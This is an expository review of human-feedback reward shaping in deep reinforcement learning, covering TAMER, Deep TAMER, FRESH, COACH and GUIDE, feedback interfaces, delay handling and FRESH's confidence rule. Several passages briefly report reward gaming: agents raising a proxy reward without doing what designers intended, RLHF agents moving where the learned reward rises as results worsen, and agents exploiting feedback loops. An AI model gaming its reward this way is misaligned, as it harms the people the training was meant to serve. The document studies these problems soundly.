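# Human feedback as reward shaping in deep reinforcement learning: methods, evidence and generalisation across environments

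## What it means to shape an agent's reward with human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions. The task, which might be a video game or a simulated robot, is the agent's environment, and the number the agent receives after each step is the environment reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses neural networks so that it can learn from raw inputs such as screen images. The agent has to work out from the rewards which actions to repeat, because nobody shows it the correct ones. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that learning one video game this way can take millions of samples. Human feedback can speed up learning. A person, the trainer, watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it does. Reward shaping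 converts those signals into extra reward, which the agent receives on top of the environment reward.

### A strike with no points

In the Atari game Bowling, it is easy to see where a person could help. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses the game to test a shaping method of the same name, short for Feedback-based REward SHaping. A game lasts ten rounds, with two chances to roll in each. The agent has four actions: do nothing, up, down and fire. It moves up or down to pick a release point, fires the ball, and gets one chance to steer it.

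The scoring makes the game difficult to learn. When the agent knocks down every pin in one turn, the points arrive only at the end of the next turn, added to whatever that turn earned. If the agent bowls a strike and then misses everything, it receives nothing after the strike and a large reward after the miss. A learner that credits whatever came just before the reward will credit the miss rather than the strike, and may need many games to correct the error. A person watching the screen can press "good" as soon as the pins fall.

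A little vocabulary makes this precise. A state, s, is the situation in which the agent acts; for Xiao and colleagues it is a stack of four consecutive greyscale screen images. An action, a, is one of the four moves. A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, sometimes by giving each action a probability. The return, G, is the sum of all rewards r from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

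G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count in the return. At γ = 0.99, points that arrive 200 steps after the roll that earned them count for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of their original value. The agent tries to learn a policy with the highest expected return.

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

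Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Averaging the Q-values over the actions the policy would pick gives the value of the state, V(s). The advantage is how far one action beats that average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of a good action, unlike its reward, shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose two release points have Q-values of 10 and 6, and the policy picks each half the time. Then V is 8 and the advantages are +2 and −2. If the agent learns to pick the better point every time, V rises to 10 and that point's advantage falls to zero.

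Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, call the environment reward flawless, since it defines what counts as good play, but poor in information. Human feedback is rich in information because the trainer has some idea of where an action will lead and can judge it at once. But trainers also make mistakes, get bored and settle for low standards. Much of the work in this field aims to gain speed from human feedback without inheriting its mistakes.

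### From animal training to deep networks

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who put it into print in 1951, used it to mean rewarding closer and closer approximations of the behaviour the trainer wants. To get a dog to ring a bell, a trainer might first reward it for looking at the bell, then for walking up to it, and then for touching it. Researchers later applied the idea to robots. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a computational model of the process on a mobile robot, which learned several distinct tasks by editing the same set of innate behaviours. Other groups later tried clicker training on robotic and simulated dogs. In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent maximised the sum of human and environment reward.

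Most later work refers back to TAMER, "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2008) proposed it in *TAMER* and tried it on Tetris, and Knox and Stone (2009) set out the fuller version in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer has two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The agent treats each press as a label on what it has just done and uses supervised learning to fit a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any state. The agent does not update the model when neither key is pressed, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away or is satisfied. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

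A TAMER agent chooses the action it predicts the trainer will rate most highly, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback because an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term consequences before responding to it. The predicted feedback, Ĥ, doesn't have to match the size of the trainer's feedback. If Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer would, the resulting policy is the same. The agent also doesn't usually need a separate mechanism for trying new actions, because if the trainer keeps disapproving of one action, its predicted feedback falls below that of another and the agent switches.

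Training under TAMER ignores the environment reward. Knox and Stone deliberately left it out to give the trainer full control over the agent's behaviour, and used it only to score the agents. The drawback is that the agent can learn only what the trainer's feedback conveys.

Their agents relied on simple linear models. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell et al., 2017) replaced these with a deep network, which let people train agents that see only pixels. In a parallel line of work that brought back the environment reward, Knox, Setapen and Stone had an agent learn from that reward and human feedback at once. FRESH does the same with deep networks, using the trainer's "good" and "bad" labels for states and actions.

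### Four places for a human signal

In a footnote to their 2009 TAMER paper, Knox and Stone explain that "shaping" in reinforcement learning more often means combining an extra signal and the environment reward into one signal. TAMER is shaping in Skinner's sense and does not combine the two signals. Because the word has both meanings, it is safer to distinguish methods by where the human signal enters the learner.

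| Where the signal enters | What the learner does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the environment reward | trains on r + w·Ĥ(s, a) | FRESH |
| In place of the environment reward | uses Ĥ alone | TAMER, Deep TAMER |
| Scaling policy updates | makes action a more or less likely in proportion to the feedback | COACH |
| Choosing actions | picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w·Ĥ(s, a) | action biasing |

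Here w is the weight given to the trainer's feedback. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats feedback as an advantage, on the assumption that trainers judge an agent relative to its current performance. Action biasing, one of the two techniques in the 2011 study by Knox and colleagues, uses Q-values learned from the environment reward alone. Policy shaping, a related method, treats feedback as a label for whether an action was right or wrong.

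Knox and colleagues show that adding a trainer's predicted approval to the reward and using it to bias the choice of action differ in how far ahead the agent sums that approval. An agent that trains on r + Ĥ, the environment reward plus predicted approval, in effect learns a separate Q-value for each term, with the same discount factor, and adds the two. If the discount factor for approval is set to zero, the second Q-value reduces to Ĥ(s, a), the predicted approval for this one action, and the method becomes action biasing. An agent that sums approval far ahead may find that circling through approved states increases its return. Potential-based shaping prevents this by adding extra reward in a way that leaves the best policies unchanged.

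*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey by Anis Najar and Mohamed Chetouani, instead classifies methods by the stage at which advice enters: the reward function, the value function, the policy or the final decision. This scheme is useful for building a system, but it has no separate category for methods that discard the environment reward.

### The 2026 classification, and what hangs on a label

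Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 review, does give them one. It sorts methods by what becomes of the task's own reward:

- C1, reward shaping proper, keeps the reward and adds to it.
- C2, reward replacement, trains on a substitute.
- C3 moves existing reward to other time steps, or recomputes it as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Crediting a strike's points to the roll that earned them would be a case of the former.
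- C4 leaves the reward alone and acts elsewhere, for instance on the policy update or the choice of action.

C2 includes TAMER, Deep TAMER and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. C4 includes COACH and policy shaping.

These labels are Bahrpeyma's own, and older papers often classify methods differently. Zhang and colleagues list TAMER and Deep TAMER under "reward shaping", but add that the human reward may completely replace the environment's. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes TAMER's signal as a supplement to the environment reward, whereas *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that TAMER does not allow the two to be combined directly. The 2009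 footnote confirms the 2018 account.

Whether human feedback is added to the environment's reward or replaces it affects how results should be read. When feedback is added, an experimenter can set its weight w to zero and get the same learner without the trainer, and the difference between the two measures what the trainer contributed. TAMER has no such control, because without the trainer it has nothing to learn from, and comparing it with an ordinary reinforcement learner changes both the signal and the algorithm. The same problem affects comparisons between published scores. FRESH and Deep TAMER were both tested on Bowling, but the FRESH agent learned from the game's points and a trainer, while the Deep TAMER agent had only a trainer. The gap between their scores therefore cannot by itself show which method makes better use of feedback.

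The label also matters because the proofs that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged apply directly only to C1. When a substitute replaces the original reward, training no longer uses the original, so a designer would need a separate argument linking the two.

The review's definitions are worth adopting, but its finding that no human-feedback method counts as C1 calls for caution. FRESH and the reward-adding technique of Knox, Setapen and Stone both meet the C1 definition, because each adds a model of the trainer's feedback to the environment reward and revises that model while the agent learns. The category is probably empty because of which papers Bahrpeyma chose, since the review used a representative pool rather than a systematic search of the literature.

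### When the written reward is sparse or wrong

Environment reward is flawless only where the score is the goal, as in an Atari game. Elsewhere somebody has to write the reward, and it may come too rarely for the agent to learn from, or be a proxy that the agent can increase without doing what its designers wanted. Human feedback interests people who work on overseeing AI systems because it lets a person correct training without first turning a judgement into a formula. Giving feedback also takes less skill than giving a demonstration. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a trainer has to judge the agent's behaviour accurately but need not be an expert at performing the task. That is attractive if the agent may come to outperform its overseers.

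Sparse reward and wrong reward call for different remedies. If the reward is sparse, it makes sense to add human feedback and to require that the addition leave the best policies unchanged. If the reward is wrong, adding feedback leaves the wrong term in the sum, where the trainer has to outweigh it, and a guarantee that the best policies stay the same preserves the mistake. Replacing the reward avoids this but brings a different risk. Bahrpeyma describes how, in RLHF, the agent can move into situations unlike those that people compared, where the learned reward keeps rising while the results get worse for the people it was meant to serve.

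### Three meanings of "generalises"

Papers in this field regularly report that something generalises, and they can mean at least three things by it.

Claims that human feedback generalises are often about the feedback model, the network that predicts what the trainer would say. A trainer can label only a small share of the states an agent encounters. For the game Bowling, Xiao and colleagues began with 500 feedback signals from random play, and the network had to extend those judgements to screens nobody had labelled. The network produces a prediction even for screens unlike those it was trained on, so FRESH trains several copies of its output layers and discards predictions on which the copies disagree too much. The natural test of this generalisation is to compare the model's predictions with a trainer's labels on states held back from training.

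The claim may instead be that the trained policy still works on levels or starting positions the agent never practised. Good predictions of feedback do not guarantee this. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) lists a related problem among the basic difficulties of reinforcement learning: what an agent learns while exploring may not carry over to unseen states, even within the same environment. To test the policy, researchers freeze it and run it on levels kept out of training.

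Generalisation can also apply to the method, meaning the whole procedure of collecting feedback, modelling it and training on it. To say that a method generalises is to predict that someone could start again in a new environment, with a new agent and perhaps a new trainer, and again do better than without the feedback. Thousands of labelled screens from Bowling still count as one environment. Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH in two environments, Bowling and the downhill game Skiing. They kept the weights on the human signal the same in both, which is mildly encouraging, but for Skiing they collected 5,000 feedback signals before training began, ten times as many as for Bowling.

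## Collecting feedback and matching it to what the agent did

Before an agent can learn from a trainer's "good" or "bad", the software has to match that feedback to the action the trainer was judging. This is easy when the trainer labels a paused image, but harder when the game runs at 20 frames a second, because the action has passed by the time the trainer presses a key. The way researchers collect feedback therefore determines how uncertain that match is, and it also affects how consistent the trainer is likely to be.

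### Live play or replay

Live feedback can change the agent's behaviour while the trainer is still watching. In *Deep TAMER*, each new signal immediately updates the network that predicts the trainer's feedback, and the program also retrains on stored signals every ten steps. Trainers gave about one signal per 25 steps, or on the order of 1,000 in a 15-minute session. The method doesn't need a simulator running in the background, so it is a candidate for use on physical robots.

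For FRESH, Xiao and colleagues instead show the trainer recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary to reduce the effect of reaction time. Someone who needs a second to respond is 20 frames late at 20 frames a second, five frames late at 5 frames a second, and not late at all if the recording waits for an answer. However, a recording shows how the agent behaved under an earlier policy. This does little harm if a label describes the action itself, but it is a problem for methods such as COACH, which treat feedback as an evaluation of the current policy.

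### Buttons, scores and comparisons

Good and bad buttons are quick to explain and their labels are easy to use, but a near miss and a disaster both count as bad. Numerical scores can record the difference, though researchers have tended to distrust them. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that people usually give non-optimal numerical rewards.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how much noisier scores are than good-or-bad ratings. They showed 90 crowdworkers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them they were repeats. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected if workers chose ratings uniformly at random.

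| What counts as agreement | Workers' agreement with themselves | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Same good/bad label | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| Scores within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scores within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Workers seldom repeated an exact score, but when scores within two points count as a match, they were as consistent as good/bad labels. That tolerance is generous, but labels are even more likely to match by chance, so the scores compare well. Scoring also took little extra time, with sessions averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds, compared with 29 minutes 22 seconds for labels. When Yu and colleagues split the scores into a positive and a negative group and rescaled them, the robot learned better from them than from plain labels.

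An interface can help people score consistently. The one in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows users four trajectories they have already scored, two with similar predicted returns and two with similar movements, and lets them revise those scores. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy on a simulated button-pressing task, although only a handful of people took part.

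In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) collect a rating at every step. The trainer hovers a mouse over a window, and the cursor's position sets a rating between −1 and 1. They argue that hovering interrupts the trainer less than clicking, conveys finer judgements and gives the agent continuous feedback. However, the trainer loses the option of staying silent, which TAMER allowed, and a cursor left in the window keeps supplying ratings that nobody intended.

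Comparisons don't require the trainer to keep a scale consistent, only to say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. They suit recordings more than live play, where the trainer sees one piece of behaviour at a time. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users set a slider between two options instead of choosing one. The slider sped up learning, although users found the plain choice slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, just as expressive. In the experiments of *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, people found comparing more demanding and frustrating than rating one piece of behaviour at a time. Those experiments also suggest a limit on finer scales, since both too many and too few rating classes hurt learning.

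### What to judge, and when to pass

People can label an action by whether it was a good move in that situation, or a state by whether it is a good situation to be in. In Bowling, Xiao and colleagues found that action labels alone worked nearly as well as both kinds together, while state labels alone did not produce a high score. One likely reason is that knowing a position is promising doesn't help much in choosing the next move. This result comes from a single game, and state labels might do better in a maze, where most of the task is reaching the right corridor.

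FRESH also lets trainers answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording, and it does not train on either response. This saves time and keeps guesses out of the data. The crowdworkers who rated the robot arm had to rate each clip to reach the next one, and some of their inconsistency may come from clips they would rather have skipped. However, people who are allowed to pass may do so on the hardest cases, which leaves the feedback model without labels where they would help most.

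### Who decides when to give feedback

In TAMER, the trainer gives feedback whenever something seems to merit it, while FRESH collects a batch of labels every 30 games. Until recently there was little evidence on which arrangement gives better feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 records published between 2020 and 2025 and kept 20 in which real people helped train a robot and the researchers measured effects on both. It found no generally preferred way to collect feedback. Researchers had used on-screen buttons, speech, cameras and brain signals. Eight of the studies counted the signals people gave, but only two checked whether the signals were correct and only one examined their timing. Many of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The review may have missed relevant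 work because it searched only one database and the field has no settled vocabulary.

Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment on the timing of feedback. Participants in virtual reality sorted crates in a workshop while a robot carried the crates back and forth, crossing the paths of two other robots. They answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" in a pop-up by choosing thumbs up or thumbs down. Of the 44 people in the analysis, 23 opened the pop-up whenever they liked, and the system prompted the other 21 after every third crate the robot delivered.

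Prompted people gave more feedback, an average of 9.2 responses each against 5.2 from people who chose when to respond, with no credible difference in workload or in time spent on each response. But 93% of the prompted responses were positive, against 78% of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered responses were much more closely related to how safe people felt, as measured by a questionnaire after the session. Among people who volunteered feedback, each additional unit on the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. Among prompted people the factor was about 1.07, which is hardly any relationship. The size of this difference is very uncertain, with an estimate of 1.0 on the log-odds scale and a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. Volunteered feedback may also have been more sensitive to how close the robot came to hitting the participant, but the credible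 interval for that difference just includes zero.

The result favours letting people speak up when something bothers them, but several features of the design weaken this evidence. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in an approving mood. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always literally "sufficient". Volunteering a complaint may also have affected how people answered the questionnaire afterwards. The robot did not learn from any of the responses, so the experiment shows which feedback matched people's feelings but did not test which would train a better robot.

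Waiting for trainers to volunteer feedback also has a practical weakness, which is that some give none. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four further participants for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to let trainers respond freely but also prompt them occasionally, preferably at random moments, so that quiet stretches get some labels.

### Spreading a late signal over past actions

In live training, the trainer's reaction time separates each signal from the behaviour that prompted it, and the program doesn't know how long the trainer took. Deep TAMER handles this by assuming a probability distribution for the delay, f_delay. Suppose an action began at time tˢ and ended at time tᵉ, and the trainer pressed a key at time tᶠ. The action's importance weight, w, is the probability that the key press referred to it:

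w(tˢ, tᵉ, tᶠ) = ∫ f_delay(t) dt, with t running from tᶠ − tᵉ to tᶠ − tˢ

The limits of the integral are the shortest and longest delays that would connect the key press to the action. The weight then multiplies the model's squared error on that action, so that the training loss is

w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where h is the trainer's signal and Ĥ(s, a) is the model's prediction of it.

*Deep TAMER* uses a uniform distribution of feedback delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. An action's weight is therefore the time it spent in the window from 4 to 0.2 seconds before the key press, divided by the window's length of 3.8 seconds. An action that began three seconds before the key press and ended one second before it has a weight of 2/3.8, or 0.53.

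Actions in Bowling are much shorter. At about 20 frames a second, each lasts 0.05 seconds, so its weight is 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. The window holds 3.8/0.05 = 76 frames, so one key press labels about 76 frames, with weights that add up to 1.

Because the assumed distribution is flat, the weights rule out frames that are too recent or too old but treat the rest alike, so they cannot pick out the frame the trainer had in mind. If the trainer approves of a release point, the bowler's aimless shuffling a second earlier gets the same credit. With a signal every 25 frames or so, each frame also falls inside the windows of about three signals, and training pulls its prediction towards their average. Repetition can correct misplaced credit, because a move that regularly comes before approval ends up with a high prediction, while one that comes before both approval and disapproval ends up with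 a middling one. Bowling offers plenty of repetition, unlike a task in which situations rarely recur.

Evidence from the related field of imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert, suggests that treating every step in a window alike can harm learning. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised a simulated car and took over the controls when it went wrong. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, which suggested to the researchers that the window contained both good and bad driving.

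### Shifting the whole stream

GUIDE's mouse interface supplies a value at every step, so the program can use a single delay, d, instead of a time window. It credits the rating given at time t + d to what the agent was doing at time t. After preliminary trials on themselves, Zhang and colleagues set d to 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in their other two tasks, finding treasure in a maze and playing hide-and-seek.

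A fixed shift assigns each rating to a single moment instead of spreading it over several seconds, but if the assumed delay is wrong, every rating is matched to the wrong behaviour. In the data from these tasks, ten consecutive ratings cover five seconds, so an error of one second misplaces each rating by two entries. Trainers with quicker reflexes tended to produce better hide-and-seek agents, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these trainers' ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. Because reaction times differ, fitting the shift to each trainer in a short warm-up would be an obvious improvement.

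Zhang and colleagues present the constant delay as a way to avoid tuning, but they still needed different values for different tasks. When they used Deep TAMER for comparison, they also narrowed its window to between 0.2 and 1 second in the maze and hide-and-seek tasks. As with FRESH and Deep TAMER, the scores cannot show which treatment of delay is better, because only GUIDE also learned from the environment reward.

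### When people wait on purpose

Neither the window nor the shift accounts for a trainer who sees a mistake and deliberately waits before responding. Zhu and colleagues found that the people supervising their car sometimes failed to react in time, and at other times saw it slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. Such delays could well grow as the agent improves and people come to trust it, so a delay measured at the start of training may be too short by the end.

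To estimate how much late interventions reduce performance, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human expert with a program and trained a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of interventions. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. For the car, they asked people after each takeover how late it had been, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that was already unavoidable. On a simulated motorway, a car trained with these answers crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 58% when the program used a preset level of lateness. Taking over the controls gives more information than pressing "bad", so these numbers won't carry over directly to reward shaping. But asking trainers how late they were takes little effort and would be easy to try with ratings.

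### The same behaviour, a different rating

Even perfectly timed feedback can be inconsistent, because people change their minds. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, suspected that trainers praise an agent for exploring early on but later mark down the same behaviour because they expect it to head for the goal. To check, they took the recorded feedback of all 50 people who had trained agents with GUIDE and plotted short stretches of play on a two-dimensional map, using features from an image-recognition network to place similar stretches close together. They coloured each point by the trainer's rating. Neighbouring points would share a colour if the trainer were consistent, but for most trainers they did not, although the effect was less obvious in Bowling. Ji and Chen also matched similar stretches from different times in one trainer's sessions and found nearly identical screens with very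 different ratings.

The maps are better evidence of inconsistency than of drift. Carelessness, a wrong delay setting, or a detail that affects the trainer's ratings but not the image network's output would also mix the colours. Drift implies that ratings move in some direction over time, and Ji and Chen report no statistic showing this. Their remedy of comparing only ratings given within a few seconds of each other makes sense if the trainer's standards change slowly.

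The repeated clips of the robot arm offer firmer evidence because workers rated identical clips both times. Yu and colleagues found that 74 of the 90 workers changed their average rating by more than 0.5 on the ten-point scale or 0.05 on the good/bad one. The two sets of ratings differed significantly for 27 of the 45 people giving scores and 15 of the 45 giving labels. Most of the workers who shifted became more generous, the opposite of the rising standards Ji and Chen had in mind. The robot arm was not improving, so people had no reason to expect more of it, but the result still means designers shouldn't build in a correction that assumes trainers always get stricter.

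Mixing a few previously rated clips into a session is a simple way to check for both problems. The new ratings will be mostly higher or mostly lower than the old ones if the trainer's standards have drifted, and some higher and some lower if the trainer has stopped paying attention.

### Misreading the learner

A prompt and consistent trainer can still be wrong about what the agent has learned. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at three stages of training. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. The observers judged progress well. They noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the medicine robot faster later, which matched the robots' actual rewards.

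Their explanations of how the robots learned were less reliable. Observers readily credited the robots with memory, reasoning and plans. In an earlier round of interviews with nine people, one observer thought that an agent crossing a frozen lake wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Another thought it had gained "some sort of sense of the second row being a bad row". The agent stored a separate value for every move on every square, so it could not learn from one square that the whole row was dangerous. A trainer who thought it could might stop correcting it too soon.

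None of these observers gave feedback, so the study cannot show how much such mistakes harm training. But Hilpert and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Mark Ho and others in which people taught with rewards. The teachers used rewards to communicate, as if the learner would understand what they meant, and their feedback created loops that a reward-maximising agent could exploit.

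## Learning a model of the feedback and adding it to the reward

After matching each feedback signal to the agent's behaviour, most methods train a network on these pairs and use it to evaluate the rest of the agent's play. The designer then has to convert the evaluations into numbers and scale them relative to the environment reward. FRESH is a useful example because Xiao and colleagues published almost every step and tested several of them separately.

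### How FRESH learns from labels

Training begins with 100 recordings of random play. The program sorts them by score and shows the trainer the best ones first, presumably because little of the random play is good. Bad labels outnumbered good ones by about five to one. The trainer then labels later games, and after every 300 new labels the program retrains the feedback network on all the labels so far.

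The feedback network receives the same four screen images as the agent, but with the score removed. Shared layers extract visual features and pass them to 20 small output networks, or heads, ten for evaluating actions and ten for evaluating states. A diagram in Xiao's *Reward Shaping in Single and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that each action head outputs a probability for every available action, and these add up to 1. Each state head outputs a single probability that the state is good.

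The program randomly chooses which heads train on each label, so each head learns from a different subset of the data. This is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. If the heads' predictions for a screen match, they probably don't depend on a few chance labels. Xiao and colleagues preferred this to relying on a single network's probabilities, because a network can give a high probability even when its prediction is uncertain. But the heads share their early layers, so they may all make the same mistake.

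Suppose the trainer labels action a in state s, with h = 1 for good and h = 0 for bad. Let f(b) be the head's probability that action b is the best one in that state. The loss for an action label is

L_action = −h log f(a) − (1 − h) log Σ f(b), summing over every action b except a

For a state label, let g(s) be the head's probability that the state is good. The loss is

L_state = −h log g(s) − (1 − h) log(1 − g(s))

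Both losses are large when the head gave a low probability to the trainer's answer.

Because the action probabilities add up to 1, the sum in the action loss is 1 − f(a). A good label therefore pushes f(a) towards 1 and a bad label pushes it towards 0. Xiao and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one best action, so the loss treats a "good" action as the best one. In Bowling, waiting and moving up may both be fine. If the trainer approves of both in the same state, the loss is lowest when the head gives each a probability of 50%, and the agent can get a bonus only for the one that ends up slightly more probable.

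### From predictions to reward

To make a prediction, FRESH averages the heads. The action bonus, r_a, is 1 if the agent takes the action with the highest average probability and the action heads agree closely enough. The state bonus, r_s, is 1 if the agent's action leads to a state that the state heads rate as good, with an average probability above 0.5, and they too agree closely enough. Otherwise each bonus is 0. With r_e as the environment reward, the agent trains on

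r = r_e + 0.2 r_a + 0.1 r_s

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. After a step from state s to state s′, training moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Xiao and colleagues used a variant called double Q-learning, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values. Apart from the new r, the learning algorithm stays the same. An agent that releases the ball from a promising spot can now earn 0.2 immediately, without waiting for the points.

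Neither bonus can be negative, so a "bad" label never subtracts reward. An agent that repeats an action the trainer labelled bad gets only the environment reward, the same as for an action on which the heads disagree. FRESH's one penalty applies to steps where the screen barely changes. It depends on the pixels rather than the trainer's labels, and is meant to stop the agent from lingering where it collects bonuses.

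A "bad" label moves probability to the other actions, and one of those may then earn a bonus although the trainer never approved of it. Skiing has three actions: do nothing, left and right. If a head starts with equal probabilities and learns that left is bad, the probabilities of the other two rise equally towards a half. With five bad labels for every good one, the network has to learn a lot by elimination. That is feasible with three or four actions but would take many more labels with a dozen.

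### Testing the confidence rule

The confidence rule should filter out cases like this, where the heads' predictions have little basis. For actions, the program takes the highest-scoring action from each of the ten heads and calculates the standard deviation of the action numbers. Confidence is 1 minus that deviation. Xiao and colleagues set the threshold, β_a, to 1.0, so a prediction passes if the deviation is below 1.0.

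The trouble is that action numbers are only names. If k of the ten heads vote for one action and the rest vote for another whose number is d higher or lower, the standard deviation is

d √(k(10 − k)/90)

The result depends on d, which has nothing to do with how much the heads disagree.

| Votes of the ten heads | Standard deviation | Passes at 1.0? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for action 0, 5 for action 1 | 0.53 | Yes |
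| 5 for action 0, 5 for action 2 | 1.05 | No |
| 5 for action 0, 5 for action 3 | 1.58 | No |
| 9 for action 0, 1 for action 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 8 for action 0, 2 for action 3 | 1.26 | No |

The rule accepts an even split between neighbouring action numbers but rejects an 8–2 majority if the two heads in the minority chose a distant number. If the program numbers the Bowling actions in the order Xiao and colleagues list them (do nothing, up, down, fire), heads split evenly between up and down would count as confident, even though the two moves are opposites. In Skiing, a "bad" label for left could split the heads between do nothing (0) and right (2), and the rule would reject the prediction. But a "bad" label for doing nothing could split them between left (1) and right (2), and the rule would accept the prediction.

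Tightening the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At 0.5, a 7–3 split between neighbouring actions still passes (0.48), while nine heads agreeing and one choosing an action two numbers away is rejected (0.63). It would be better to count votes, for example by requiring at least eight of the ten heads to agree, because the result wouldn't depend on how the actions were numbered.

The flaw probably did little harm in Bowling, where about 97% of the action predictions passed the threshold of 1.0. It is a bigger problem for applying the method to other games. The full Atari controller has 18 actions, and an even split between the first and the last would give a deviation of about 9. A designer would have to choose a new threshold for each game, and that threshold would still depend on how the actions are numbered.

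For states, Xiao and colleagues say only that they computed confidence "similarly", and Xiao repeats the word in the dissertation. This could mean taking the standard deviation of the heads' yes-or-no votes or of their probabilities. The program must have used the probabilities, because a threshold of 0.02 kept about 85% of predictions and a threshold of 0.2 kept about 97%. With ten heads, the standard deviation of the votes is 0 if they are unanimous and at least 0.32 otherwise, so both thresholds would have accepted only unanimous votes and kept the same share.

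This version has no numbering problem, but it treats agreement among the heads as certainty. If all ten heads give a state a 52% chance of being good, the deviation is 0 and the agent receives the full state bonus, even though the prediction is close to 50/50. A designer could avoid this by also requiring the average probability to be well above 0.5.

### Which parts mattered in Bowling

Xiao and colleagues changed parts of FRESH one at a time in Bowling to find out which ones accounted for its performance. They reused labels from the main experiment and trained the feedback network once, before the agent started learning, so these tests leave out the interaction between trainer and agent.

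- **Type of label.** Action labels alone were enough to beat the human expert's score, but state labels alone were not.
- **Number of heads.** Of 1, 5, 10 and 20 heads, ten gave the highest average score and the least variation. A single head scored below the human expert on average, and its results varied widely.
- **Thresholds.** The standard pair, 1.0 for actions and 0.02 for states, beat having no thresholds. It also beat lowering the action threshold to 0.5, which rejected about 15% of predictions, and raising the state threshold to 0.2.

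Using a single head removes both the averaging and the confidence rule, because one head has no disagreement to measure, so that result alone doesn't show which one matters. The test with no thresholds helps to separate the two, since it keeps the averaging of ten heads and drops only the filtering. Its lower score suggests that filtering helps, despite the odd way it measures disagreement between action heads. Xiao and colleagues conjecture that 20 heads did worse than ten because too many heads make training harder, but they did not test this.

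The best setting in each comparison was the one used in the main experiment, as would be expected if the researchers had tuned the settings on Bowling. Skiing is a better check on the number of heads and the thresholds, because the agent still matched the human expert there with the same values. But the researchers did not repeat the individual tests in Skiing.

### GUIDE's plain sum

GUIDE has less machinery. After correcting the trainer's mouse ratings for delay, Zhang and colleagues add each one to the environment reward for the same step:

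r = r_human + r_env

The rating is added to the reward without weights or thresholds, and disapproval lowers the total. Because the rating counts as ordinary reward, the sum works with standard learning algorithms. Zhang and colleagues used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which suits actions that vary continuously, such as how far to move.

While the trainer is giving ratings, GUIDE also trains a feedback model, which Zhang and colleagues call a simulator of human feedback. The model learns by regression, adjusting its prediction, Ĥ(s, a), to be as close as possible to the trainer's rating. To keep it from memorising the ratings, they held back one trajectory in five and used the error on those trajectories to decide when to stop training. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and the model's predictions replace the ratings for another ten.

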